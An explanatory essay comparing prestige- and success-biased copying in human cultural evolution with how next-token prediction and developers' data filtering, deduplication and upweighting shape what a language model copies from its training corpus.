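# Selective copying in humans and next-token prediction in language models

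## Selective and unselective copying, and how a language model is trained

People learn a great deal by copying others, but they copy some people far more readily than others. Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs and habits spread and change as people learn them from each other, and researchers in the field have been working out whom people copy and when since the 1980s. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn from people, through text that people have written. But in the first and largest stage of training, the same training rule applies to every writer's text, and developers do much of the selecting when they choose which text to include.

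A four-year-old hears a story in which a pirate captain boasts that only fools keep promises. Her father reads the captain's lines in a nasty voice, the other characters loathe the captain, and on the last page he goes overboard. She may repeat the boast for a week, but if she tries to be like anyone in the book, it will probably be the girl who outwits him. For a language model, the same page is a sequence of words to predict. After "only fools keep", the training procedure adjusts the model so that "promises" becomes slightly more probable as the next word. It treats the girl's reply a few lines later the same way. The surrounding text does show that the captain is a liar who comes to a bad end, and a model can use that to predict his next line better, but nothing in the procedure marks him as someone not to imitate.

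### Copying with and without preferences

Both cases are forms of social learning, learning that depends on observing other individuals or the things they have made. The person or source a learner copies from is the demonstrator. (Much of the literature uses the term "model" instead, in a sense unrelated to language models.) A demonstrator need not be present or even alive, since a learner can copy from a book. The learner copies a cultural variant, which is one of several competing beliefs, practices or wordings, such as planting early rather than late, or saying "sofa" rather than "couch".

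The simplest learner has no preferences. It copies without bias, adopting each variant with a probability equal to that variant's share among those observed. *Unbiased transmission* (Acerbi, Mesoudi and Smolla, 2022) simulates a population of such learners, in which each newcomer copies a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. If 60 of a village's 100 farmers plant early and 40 plant late, a newcomer has a 60% chance of copying an early planter, so about 60 of the next 100 newcomers will plant early. The exact number varies by chance. In a village of 100, anything from 55 to 65 early planters would be unremarkable, while in a population of 10,000 the share would hardly change from one generation to the next. Over many generations, chance alone can eliminate one of the two practices in the village.

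Unbiased copying doesn't systematically make any variant more common, so it is a good baseline. If 80 of the next 100 newcomers plant early, something besides random copying is probably influencing them. One candidate is a transmission bias, which is any tendency that makes a variant or a demonstrator more likely to be copied than frequency alone would predict. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, sort these biases into three families.

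- Content bias is a preference for a variant because of what it is, whoever shows it. The newcomer plants early because early crops visibly escape the August drought.
- Frequency-dependent bias is a preference that depends on how common a variant is. Its best-known form is conformist bias: the newcomer sees that 60% of farmers plant early and does the same with a probability above 60%, say 75%. (Merely ending up with the majority 60% of the time is unbiased copying.)
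- Demonstrator-based bias is a preference for certain people, whatever they happen to do. A newcomer with a success bias copies the farmer with the fullest barn. One with a prestige bias copies the farmer to whom the others go for advice, which is handy when nobody can see inside the barns.

The families overlap. Nakata and colleagues point out that copying the person whom most others copy is conformity in the choice of demonstrator, although the literature classes it under prestige. The terms also overlap: "direct bias", "content bias" and "trait-based bias" all mean the same thing. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, complains about the terminology in a programming tutorial.

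That tutorial's lesson on content bias, *Model 3*, also contains a formula that shows how much a weak preference can do. Let *p* be the share of early planters. Each late planter meets one farmer at random and, if that farmer plants early, switches with probability *s*. The share in the next round is then

*p*′ = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)*s*

The last term is the fraction of farmers who switch. A fraction 1 − *p* of farmers could switch, a fraction *p* of those meet an early planter, and a fraction *s* of those who meet one are persuaded. With *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.1, one round raises the share of early planters from 60% to 62.4%, a change nobody in the village would notice. After about forty rounds, the share passes 99%.

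Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, uses "bias" in its statistical sense of "nonrandom", with no negative connotation. A transmission bias is a systematic preference, not the prejudice discussed in debates about AI systems, and it may be a very good one to have. Nakata and colleagues recount a theoretical result by the anthropologist Alan Rogers that copying at random need not leave individuals any better off than finding things out for themselves, partly because copied information may be out of date. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, gives the example of a visitor looking for dinner in a strange town, who gains little by following the first person in the street and does better to look for a restaurant full of customers. But a preference can also lead people astray, and prestige can spread harmful habits along with useful ones. Experiments and field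 studies are needed to find out how strongly people really favour the prestigious and the successful.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a sequence, an idea that has been around for decades (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, *Language Models*, 2023). More precisely, it predicts the next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. The list has 250,624 entries for the larger models in K2-Horizon, a family of six models that a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released in 2026 with nearly all of their training materials. Given a stretch of text, a language model outputs a probability for every token on its list.

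A model's corpus is the body of text on which developers train it, and pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each position in the corpus, the procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make that token somewhat more probable. Nobody has to label the text beforehand. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a document as a dataset in which every token is the label for the context before it. The label is whatever the writer wrote. If a document contains "2 + 2 = 5", the adjustment at that position treats "5" as the right answer, and only the many documents with "4" in that place counteract it. The mathematics of the training objective determines exactly what the procedure copies and in what proportion.

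It is debatable whether this counts as social learning. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) call it "arguably" a form of imitation, since the model learns to predict things that people have produced. But they note that next-token prediction may be only what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls emulation, in which a child reproduces what an adult did. In true imitation, the child also works out what the adult was trying to do. They also note that a model in pretraining lacks the social setting in which a child learns. Hillier and colleagues suggest that a lack of true imitation may be one reason why the method needs so much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, trained on more than 200 billion tokens, while an average twelve-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million words. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens.

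The next stage, midtraining, continues next-token prediction on a smaller body of text that developers have picked with more care. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes general text with more specialised text, such as code, mathematics and instructions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, trained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining, a ratio of about sixty to one.

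Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Olmo 3 Think, a version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before answering, first learns to predict example answers to users' requests. It then trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other, so that the better kind becomes more probable. Finally, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training reinforces whatever led to a high score. These rewards select good behaviour directly, which pretraining never does, but they act on a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens. According to Ettinger and colleagues, over 90% of the computing goes into the model before post-training.

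### Where people choose the text

Pretraining may apply the same rule to every writer, but before it begins, people have already decided which writers the training data includes and how often each appears.

They first choose what to collect. The K2 Team's sources include Wikipedia, court opinions, patents, medical papers, the programmers' forum Hacker News and several huge crawls of the web. They also include PG-19, a collection of Project Gutenberg books from before 1919, so the training text does include stories about pirates. Many of the demonstrators are other language models, which wrote about 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens. The team left most of that text unchecked because it reasoned that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound working. But when one of these models ended 73% of the programming exercises it wrote with "Good luck!", often followed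 by a rocket emoji, the team cut the phrase.

Filtering by rule comes next. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. They dropped pages from blocklisted spam and pornography sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion, about 15%. Most of these rules are crude tests of form, and the pirate captain's boast would pass them all.

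Removing duplicates then cut the collection to 9.7 billion documents. Exact copies alone made up two thirds of what the filters had left. This step matters for copying because a text that a thousand sites have reproduced appears a thousand times on the raw web, and an unselective learner would give it a thousand times the weight. After duplicates are removed, it appears once. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the number of copies is a weak sign of quality and that their procedure discards it. They preferred to start from a clean collection and reintroduce repetition later, in a way they controlled.

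The developers used one small program to sort the surviving web documents into 24 topics. They used another, a quality classifier, to score each document by its resemblance to samples they had chosen as good text. They then split each topic into 20 tiers by score, which gave 480 bins, and could decide how many times to train the model on each bin. In one illustration from the report, they leave out the bottom 40% of documents and train the model on the top 5% seven times. Making a source count for more in this way is called upweighting.

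The last step is the data mixture, the share of the training text that comes from each source or topic. Olmo 3's developers had 137 billion tokens of computer code available and trained on 409 billion, so the average line of code counted about three times. Mathematical web pages counted more than four times, while Wikipedia counted for only about two thirds of its actual size. Developers can also keep the sources in their original proportions. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small model with a fully auditable training run, weights each source in proportion to its size and repeats no document. But other groups had already filtered and scored the web collections it uses, so the proportions only reflect the text those groups kept.

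The village example shows how much such choices can matter. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents about planting, 60 in favour of planting early and 40 in favour of planting late, and a learner reproduces whatever proportions it meets. Its output will be 60% in favour of early planting. Now suppose a quality classifier gives top marks to ten of the late-planting documents, and the developers show the learner each of those ten seven times. The learner then meets 60 documents for early planting and 100 for late (70 readings of the favoured ten, plus the other 30), so its output will be 62.5% in favour of late planting. The learner has copied without any preference, but the result is the same as if it had a fairly strong preference for late planting. This is an engineered bias, meaning a transmission bias that developers build into the corpus rather than one that the learner applies.

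The arithmetic above suggests that engineered biases can do for a language model what copying biases do for a person, if all that matters is which variants win. But the child who heard the pirate story also applies her preferences to the people she meets in the next book and on the next playground, whom nobody has vetted for her. A model that has copied a tilted corpus may not have acquired any such preferences, or it may have learned from the text, while getting better at prediction, which sources to rely on for what. A classifier's score or a benchmark result may also be a poor substitute for the cues that people use, such as who gets asked for advice and whose barn is full.

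## Whom people copy: the evidence for prestige and success biases

Alan Rogers found that copying at random need not leave anyone better off. This surprised many researchers, since a copier gets an answer without the trouble of finding it, and they came to call the result Rogers's paradox. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, remark that it is not really paradoxical. A simple numerical example shows how the result arises and why it helps to be selective about whom one copies.

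### Why random copying gains a village nothing

In a hypothetical village of 100 farmers, each year has one best week for planting. Farmers who plant that week harvest ten sacks of grain each, and the rest harvest none. On average, the climate shifts in one year out of five, and a new week becomes the best. An experimenter always finds the right week but uses five sacks' worth of effort on test plots, for a net gain of five sacks. A copier does no testing and plants in the week that a random farmer chose the year before.

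The first copier in a village of experimenters does very well, averaging eight sacks, because everyone she might copy had the right week last year and that week is still right in four years out of five. Copying then spreads, and copiers sometimes copy other copiers, whose answers may be years out of date. When half the village copies, a copier averages 6.7 sacks.

When 75 farmers copy, the average falls to five sacks. The 25 experimenters all have the right week, as do half of the copiers, so about 62.5% of the village is right in an average year. A copier has a 62.5% chance of picking someone who was right last year and an 80% chance that the answer still holds. Together these give a 50% chance of being right, or five sacks on average. An experimenter also earns five, so copying stops spreading, and everyone averages the same as before anyone copied. If 90 farmers copied, the copiers would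 average less than three sacks.

Copying selectively raises the average harvest. Suppose the 75 copiers can see last year's harvests and copy only farmers who had one. The experimenters guarantee that there is always somebody to copy, so the copiers are right in four years out of five, however many of them there are. They average eight sacks, and the village as a whole averages 7.25. A farmer could do better still by copying first and experimenting only if they notice the crop failing, a strategy theorists call critical social learning. If everyone did this, and noticing didn't reduce the harvest, the average would be nine sacks.

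Copying can also spread the right behaviour when learners don't choose whom to copy. In one set of simulations by Deffner and McElreath, individual learners found the right behaviour only half of the time, but those who found it were more likely to survive. Older adults were therefore right more often than chance, because many of those who had got it wrong had died. Learners who copied adults at random could then spread the right behaviour through the whole population, provided that the environment stayed the same for long enough.

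A computer tournament that Luke Rendell and colleagues reported in 2010 supports a similar conclusion. Entrants submitted strategies for a "restless multi-armed bandit", a slot machine with many levers whose payouts change over time. A strategy could try an unfamiliar lever, observe what another player was doing, or pull a lever it already knew. Strategies that relied heavily on copying did well (Yaman, Bredeche and colleagues, 2021, *Meta-control of social learning strategies*). The winner learned almost entirely by copying and gave less weight to older information. Copying worked partly because players tended to pull the best lever they knew, so anyone watching them saw mostly good levers, even without choosing whom to watch.

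Unselective copying can therefore work well if something has already filtered the behavior available to copy. People can rarely count on that, and they do much of the filtering themselves.

### Copying the successful

The obvious way to choose whom to copy is to pick whoever is doing best. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* gives an example from outside the laboratory, using contests in which entrants could reuse each other's code. Half of all entries scored above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity to the entry then in the lead. At least half the lines were new in fewer than 4% of entries.

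Success bias works less well when payouts depend heavily on luck. Yaman and colleagues simulated learners choosing between two levers, each of which pays random amounts around its own average. When the two ranges of payouts barely overlap, copying the top earner works very well, and learners who do so quickly find the better lever after the researchers swap the payouts. When the ranges overlap a lot, the top earner in any round may have been lucky with the worse lever, so learners who follow the majority do better in the long run.

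Success is often a noisy measure of skill. Even the best hunters can go for long periods without a large kill, so a newcomer would have to track the hunters' results for a long time to rank them. It would be easier to find out whom the other hunters admire.

### Prestige as a shortcut

The main theory of prestige comes from a 2001 paper by Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White. Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, sets out its steps before criticising it. In this account, people could already tell, roughly, who was good at what, and those who copied the best hunters did better than those who copied just anyone. To learn a hunter's skill, they had to stay close to him and watch for a long time, and he could send them away. In return for access, they gave him status and gifts, and excused him from some of the community's rules. Once many people deferred to skilled hunters in this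 way, newcomers could choose whom to copy by seeing whom the others hung around, instead of comparing the hunters themselves.

Henrich and Gil-White add that skilled people may compete for followers, which gives them a reason to be pleasant. They think this could explain why some high-status people are self-deprecating or keep their heads lowered.

Prestige in this sense is deference that people give freely, unlike dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. Subordinates avoid a dominant individual when they can, but they seek out a prestigious one. Prestige can also outlast success. A farmer whose harvest fails may still have as many neighbours asking for advice as before. People also copy those who are similar to them, which doesn't require admiration. A girl may copy another girl, or someone who shares her accent, because what works for a person like her will probably work for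 her too.

Nakata and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cue that learners use to recognise prestige. First-order cues are features of the demonstrator, such as a job title, smart clothes, a confident manner or a reputation for generosity. Second-order cues come from other people's behaviour towards the demonstrator, such as how many watch, consult or copy that person. The pirate captain in the bedtime story has a rank and plenty of confidence, which are first-order cues in his favour, but the other characters loathe him, which is a second-order cue against him.

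The distinction affects how culture changes. Nakata and colleagues simulated 100 agents who copied one of two equally good variants and occasionally switched at random. In the first-order version, ten agents permanently had ten times as much prestige as the rest. In the second-order version, everyone started equal, and an agent's prestige was the number of times others had copied it. When random switches were fairly common, neither variant stayed dominant for long in the first-order version. In the second-order version, one variant would become dominant and then the other would abruptly replace it, sometimes with more than 80% of the population switching in a single step. This happened because prestige had become concentrated in very few agents, so when a leading agent switched, almost everyone followed.

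Egozi and Ram (2023), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, work out the mathematics of this pile-up. In their model, copiers choose demonstrators one after another, and each copier can see the earlier choices. In simplified notation, the chance that the next copier chooses demonstrator *j* is

(*s*ⱼ + *k*ⱼ) / (*S* + *K*)

Here *s*ⱼ is how successful *j* looks, scaled by how much copiers care about success, and *k*ⱼ is the number of copiers who have already chosen *j*. *S* and *K* are their totals over all demonstrators. The process is the same as drawing balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour.

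Suppose there are only two farmers to copy, with success scores of 3 and 2. On average, the better farmer gets 60% of the followers, whether or not copiers influence each other. But their influence makes the results vary more from village to village. With 100 copiers, the worse farmer ends up with more followers in about three villages out of ten, compared with about two in a hundred if the copiers choose independently. Egozi and Ram conclude that success bias acts on culture much as natural selection acts on genes, while copying people because others have copied them acts like genetic drift, the part of evolution due to chance.

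### What the experiments found

Young children respond to second-order cues, such as whom other people watch. In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a video of two women playing with a toy in different ways while two bystanders watched only one of them, for ten seconds. In other clips, each woman appeared alone and chose between two things, such as blue and yellow water, and then the child chose. The odds that a child would copy a woman's choice were 2.4 times as high if the bystanders had watched her. With so few children, the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.6).

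A second experiment, with 48 children, varied what the women were doing when the bystanders watched them. If the bystanders had watched a woman handle objects, children favoured her way of handling other objects but not her taste in snacks. The reverse was true if the bystanders had watched her eat and drink. Children followed the watched woman 69% of the time on tests of the same kind and 52% of the time, about chance, on tests of the other kind. Chudek and colleagues argue that the gaze had not simply made one woman more memorable, since children should then have favoured her on every test. When asked whom the bystanders had looked at, only 22 children picked one of the women, and 12 of those were right.

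The effect may be narrow. In a later, larger study, Chudek and other colleagues found that children were no more likely to copy pointless actions from a prestigious adult than from any other adult.

For adults, the best evidence comes from a live online quiz. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, put 269 people into groups of about ten and gave them 100 two-choice questions. The topics were geography, art history, recognising languages and guessing which of two things was heavier. On any question, a player could press "Ask Someone Else" and copy another group member's answer. Everyone received $10, and those who scored above 85% received another $20. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them in the first 40 questions. It came entirely from what the players did, whereas some earlier experimenters had invented the prestige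 information they showed participants.

The groups differed in what players could see when they asked for help:

| Groups | First 40 questions | Last 60 questions: a choice between | What players preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random player numbers | Random player numbers or times copied | No clear preference |
| Prestige | Scores | Random player numbers or times copied | Times copied |
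| Success | Scores | Scores or times copied | Scores |

People used prestige when it reflected earlier players' knowledge of the scores, but not when they could see the scores for themselves. Both results fit the theory. The control result is less clear. The estimate leaned towards a preference for the meaningless copying counts, although its interval only just included no preference, so players may not be very good at ignoring prestige that carries no information.

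The information didn't help the players much either. Average scores were 69.7% in the prestige groups, 69.5% in the success groups and 66.9% in the control groups, and the differences were too small to be reliable. One reason is that players seldom copied, and 68 of the 225 who finished never copied anyone. Those who copied more in the prestige and success groups did tend to score higher. According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several research groups have found that people in experiments copy less than would be best for them.

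The three best players in the experiment, who each scored over 90%, all happened to be in control groups, where nobody could see their scores. Others copied them only two, three and five times. Prestige can identify the people worth copying only if someone was able, at some point, to tell who they were.

In a follow-up, *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) tested how far prestige carries from one subject to another. They ran a similar quiz with 397 people, who could choose which count to see of how often other players had been copied. Players strongly preferred the count for the current topic to the count for all topics together. They preferred the count for all topics to the count for a single different topic, and they preferred even that to a random number. Preferring specialists was not always wise, because in geography a player's overall score in the first round predicted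 later geography answers better than the earlier geography score did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.47), partly because the overall score covered four times as many questions.

Outside the laboratory, the link between prestige and knowledge is inconsistent. Chellappoo reports that in Fijian villages, success at fishing and growing yams predicted prestige far better than knowledge of medicinal plants did. Among the Tsimane', an Amazonian people, researchers found no clear association between plant knowledge and prestige. In Cornish clubs for hobbies such as chess and rowing, members' standing in the club did not predict how well they did in a quiz. The groups seemed to know this, since they chose their best quiz players rather than their most respected members to play a bonus round.

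### When the content matters more

In all of these experiments, people choose whom to copy. Often there is only one speaker, and the listener's mind selects from what that speaker says. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) measured how much the speaker's prestige matters in that situation. They commissioned two creation stories of about 850 words each. In Britain and the United States, 163 people heard one story in Received Pronunciation, a prestigious English accent, and the other in a less prestigious regional accent. After a five-minute memory game, the listeners retold the story.

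Participants recalled only about 14% of the statements. The prestigious accent raised the odds of recalling a statement by 16%. The odds were 86% higher for statements about survival, such as those about food or predators, and 7.6 times as high for statements that violated normal biology, such as a spider turning into another animal. The effect of prestige was clearest for statements with no especially memorable content.

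This is good evidence that content can outweigh prestige, but it doesn't show how much prestige matters in general. An accent is a weak first-order cue, and listeners had no reason to think that a man with a grand accent knew more about an invented myth. Remembering a story is also different from adopting a practice. And the spiders changed shape four times in a row, so repetition may explain part of their advantage. Still, Alberto Acerbi and Jamshid Tehrani got a similar result when they found no significant preference for quotations that they had attributed to famous people over quotations from unknown authors.

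Henrich and Gil-White held that prestige is unique to humans, but a study of chimpanzees calls that into question. In *Prestige Affects Cultural Learning in Chimpanzees*, Horner, Proctor and colleagues (2010) trained two females in each of two captive groups to put plastic tokens into a container in exchange for food. One female used a spotted container and the other used a striped one ten metres away. Both gave the same number of demonstrations and received the same rewards. When the other chimpanzees were given tokens, they mostly used the container of the female who was older, ranked higher and had introduced new habits before.

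The researchers swapped the containers between the groups, so a liking for spots cannot explain the result. But in both groups the favoured female had the advantage in rank, age and record of success, so the chimpanzees may have been following any of the three. Horner and colleagues point out that the onlookers sat about as close to her as to the other female, which makes fear an unlikely explanation. That counts against simple dominance, but it doesn't establish that chimpanzees have the human kind of prestige, in which individuals choose whom to copy by seeing whom others defer to.

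### Is there a special bias at all?

Chellappoo doubts that the human evidence shows a distinct prestige bias, partly because of how experimenters define prestige. They count people as prestigious if others watch or copy them, but people often admire someone without wanting to copy them. Many people admired Stephen Hawking, for example, but probably only physicists wanted to imitate his work. Chellappoo compares some of the experiments to testing whether depression is associated with low serotonin after defining depression as low serotonin.

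A deeper objection is that some behaviour attributed to prestige bias may have a simpler explanation. Joseph and Natalie Henrich found that pregnant women in Fiji learn which toxic sea creatures to avoid from their relatives and from respected "wise women", which the Henrichs treat as a case of prestige bias. Chellappoo describes a pregnant woman in Cambridge who gives up brie after asking her mother, consulting her doctor and reading the National Health Service website. We can explain her behaviour without a prestige bias, since she wants a healthy baby and asks people who are likely to know. The Fijian women may be doing the same.

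On this view, a prestige bias would add to the explanation only if it were automatic and somewhat indiscriminate, so that people copied prestigious people even when doing so made little sense. The quiz players stopped relying on prestige once they could see scores, and they cared which topic the prestige came from, as sensible people pursuing a goal would. Brand and colleagues report these results as support for the theory, but Chellappoo sees them as a reason to doubt that the theory is needed.

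The charge of circularity is easier to answer. Chudek and colleagues say openly that they use "prestige" as a technical term, not in its everyday sense. Their definition specifies which cue they are testing, but it doesn't guarantee that children will respond to that cue, and the children might well have ignored the bystanders.

Some evidence also partly answers the deeper objection, that people reason their way to copying instead of following a bias. Four-year-olds copied the woman bystanders had watched even when they could not say whom the bystanders had watched, so they are unlikely to have chosen her by reasoning. Adults may not always know what sways them either. Reddit users rank social influence low among their reasons for voting on posts, yet when researchers added fake upvotes, real ones followed. Chellappoo accepts that such evidence, if it proves typical, would favour a real bias.

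People may also learn their copying rules, rather than being born with them or consciously calculating whom to copy. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that people learn many of these rules from their culture. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) counts at least 26 copying strategies that researchers have documented since the 1980s, and argues that one simple, general mechanism of learning from reward can explain key parts of the list. Someone who gets good results from asking people whom many others consult will keep asking them, and will stop if the advice turns out badly. This would account for the flexibility that troubles Chellappoo without requiring much deliberation.

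There is strong evidence that people copy those who are successful. There is also fairly good evidence that they copy prestigious people when they cannot see who is successful, though much of it comes from quizzes. The evidence that people prefer to copy prestigious people whatever the subject is weak. A bias engineered into a language model to always favour the same sources would be more like this general preference than the flexible copying found in the experiments.

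### How prestige copying goes wrong

Even a flexible habit of copying fails when people misjudge which skills go together. Brand and colleagues suggest that this is why people treat an authority in one field as an authority in another. A physicist who wants advice on an epidemic will seek out an epidemiologist, but someone who knows little about science may see any biologist as a suitable expert. Some of this deference is reasonable, since a person who reasons well about one subject often reasons well about others. But the people who most need advice on a subject are usually the least able to tell which experts are relevant.

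People also copy habits that have nothing to do with the demonstrator's success. A novice who cannot tell whether the best hunter succeeds because of his arrows, his patience or his diet has reason to copy all three. Useless habits then spread along with useful ones, and harmful habits can too, as long as copying them all does more good than harm.

When prestige doesn't depend on success, copying prestigious people can spread behaviour that reduces survival or reproduction. Nakata and colleagues describe a model by Yasuo Ihara in which people gain prestige through behaviour that leaves them with fewer children, and the behaviour spreads because others copy them. In another model, by Alex Mesoudi, prestige bias is one of several kinds of social learning that could produce copycat suicides.

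## What next-token prediction copies, and in what proportion

People may pick up a harmful habit because someone prestigious has it, whereas a language model in pretraining can pick up anything in its corpus, whoever wrote it. How much it copies from each writer depends on the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises.

### Why the best predictor matches the corpus

At each position in the corpus, the loss is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 100%, 0.69 if 50%, and 4.6 if 1%. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus.

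Suppose that 1,000 documents contain the question "Should people keep their promises?" followed by a one-word answer. In 700 of them someone honest answers "Yes", and in 300 a villain, such as the pirate captain, answers "No". If the model gives "No" a probability of *q*, its average loss on these answers is

−0.3 log *q* − 0.7 log(1 − *q*)

This comes to 0.69 when *q* is 0.5, 0.61 when *q* is 0.3 and 0.76 when *q* is 0.1. It is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.3, the villains' share of the documents. A model that followed the majority and gave "No" only a 1% chance would have a loss of 1.39, more than twice the minimum, because it would predict the 300 villains poorly.

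The same holds for any number of possible tokens. For a given context (the text so far), let *p* be the share of cases in the corpus in which a particular token comes next, and let *q* be the model's probability for that token. The model's average loss exceeds that of a model that matches the shares exactly by −Σ *p* log(*q*/*p*), summed over the tokens. Because log *z* is never more than *z* − 1,

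Σ *p* log(*q*/*p*) ≤ Σ *p*(*q*/*p* − 1) = Σ *q* − Σ *p* = 0

The excess is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if *q* equals *p* for every token. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out that each token's ideal probability is the number of times it follows the context divided by the number of times the context occurs.

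An ideal next-token predictor does unbiased copying, conditional on the text so far. It in effect copies a random document from among those that match the context, much as an unbiased newcomer to a village copies a random farmer. It has no conformist bias, because giving the majority answer more probability than its share of those documents would raise the loss.

### How context changes the odds

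Text usually contains clues about who is speaking. Suppose the word "fool" comes before the question in 240 of the 300 villainous documents and 70 of the 700 honest ones. After "fool", the ideal predictor gives the villain's answer a probability of 240/310, or about 77%. Without that word, the probability is 60/690, or about 9%. The average over all 1,000 documents is still 30%.

A few good clues can outweigh frequency, which is easier to see with odds. The villains' frequency gives them starting odds of 3 to 7. "Fool" is eight times as common in their documents, so seeing it multiplies the odds by eight, to 24 to 7. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the odds to 192 to 7, a probability of about 96%.

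*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows this in small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The researchers trained them on artificial text, half of which mentioned Mr. Dursley, from the Harry Potter books, and half Mr. Wonka, from *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The first time "Mr." came up, the trained model could not predict which name would follow. Once either name had appeared, it predicted the same name again with high confidence. Context can also make predictions worse. When networks trained on flips of variously biased coins were shown a fair one, their predictions got worse at first because the first few flips looked like those of a biased coin.

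Riechers and colleagues argue that any model that minimises the loss must learn to use context like this, narrowing down the language, genre, author and attitude of a text as it goes along. So a good predictor does distinguish villains from honest people. But it uses the distinction to work out who is speaking, not who is worth copying. (Whether predicting villains affects how a model behaves is a separate question.)

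### What changes when developers weight the sources

Filtering and upweighting change the starting odds. If *s* stands for a source and *w*ₛ for the weight that developers give it, the ideal predictor's probability for a continuation *y* after the context *x* becomes

*q*(*y*|*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ *p*(*s*|*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*, *s*) / Σ *w*ₛ *p*(*s*|*x*)

Both sums run over all the sources. Here *p*(*s*|*x*) is the source's share of the matching documents before any weighting, and *p*(*y*|*x*, *s*) is how often that source continues with *y*. A weight of 1 leaves a source as it was, 0.5 means that developers drop half of its documents at random, and 3 means that they use each document three times. In the example, the probability of the villain's answer is then:

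| Corpus | Before looking for clues | After "fool" | Without "fool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 700 honest and 300 villainous documents | 30% | 77% | 9% |
| Half the villainous documents dropped | 18% | 63% | 5% |
| Honest documents used three times each | 12.5% | 53% | 3% |

Even with the honest documents tripled, the villain's answer is more likely than not after "fool". If a context occurs only in villainous documents, their weight cancels out of the formula, and the ideal predictor always gives the villain's answer at any weight above zero. At a weight of zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the model's output depends on what it has learned from other text.

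Which documents developers drop also matters. If all 150 of the dropped villainous documents contain "fool", the villain's answer stays at 9% in text without that word, because a filter that catches only the obvious villains leaves the subtle ones in the training data.

Models of prestige-biased copying, such as Egozi and Ram's, use the same form of weighting for demonstrators. The important difference is that each villager sets the weights by judging barns and crowds, while developers choose one set of weights before training, usually from classifier scores or test results. The model doesn't revise those weights when the advice turns out badly.

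### How closely real models match the frequencies

Real models only approximate the ideal predictor. Izzo compared the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models, with the actual frequencies in their training text, and measured the mismatch as the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to make the two agree. For a fifth of the contexts, the mismatch was about half a percentage point or less. The closest matches were mostly stock templates and bits of standard code, which nearly always continue the same way.

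Many of the worst mismatches are harmless. If a context occurs only once in the corpus, the ideal predictor gives its single continuation a probability of 100%, whereas a real model spreads probability over several plausible ones. But the match was also poor for some contexts that occur more than 10,000 times and have many possible continuations. Among frequent contexts, the largest model did worse when the continuations were more varied and evenly spread (a correlation of 0.81), although longer contexts helped.

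The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and agreement generally improved with size. Limited capacity and the consistency of different sources can also move a model away from the training frequencies, and generation settings can change the proportions again. The 30% is best read as the value that training pushes towards, which a particular model may miss.

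### What people select before developers do

Next-token prediction can fairly be called indiscriminate, but the corpus is not a random sample of what people have thought or said. Someone found each thing worth writing down, someone kept the page online, and others may have quoted or reposted it. The predictor is like a newcomer who copies farmers at random in a village where the farmers chose carefully whom to copy.

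Reposting is the easiest of these choices to count, and removing duplicates cancels much of its effect. Suppose the 700 honest documents are 100 texts that each appear on seven sites, and the 300 villainous ones are 100 texts that each appear on three. Deduplication leaves 100 of each, so the corpus no longer reflects people's preference for reposting the honest texts, and the probability of the villain's answer rises from 30% to 50%.

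But removing duplicates loses less information about popularity than the raw counts suggest. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists web templates, announcements and copied code among the common duplicates, alongside quoted text. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open language model, small groups of near-duplicates are often versions of one page, such as an annually updated staff list, while groups of 1,000 or more are usually disclaimers or terms and conditions, which people don't repost out of admiration.

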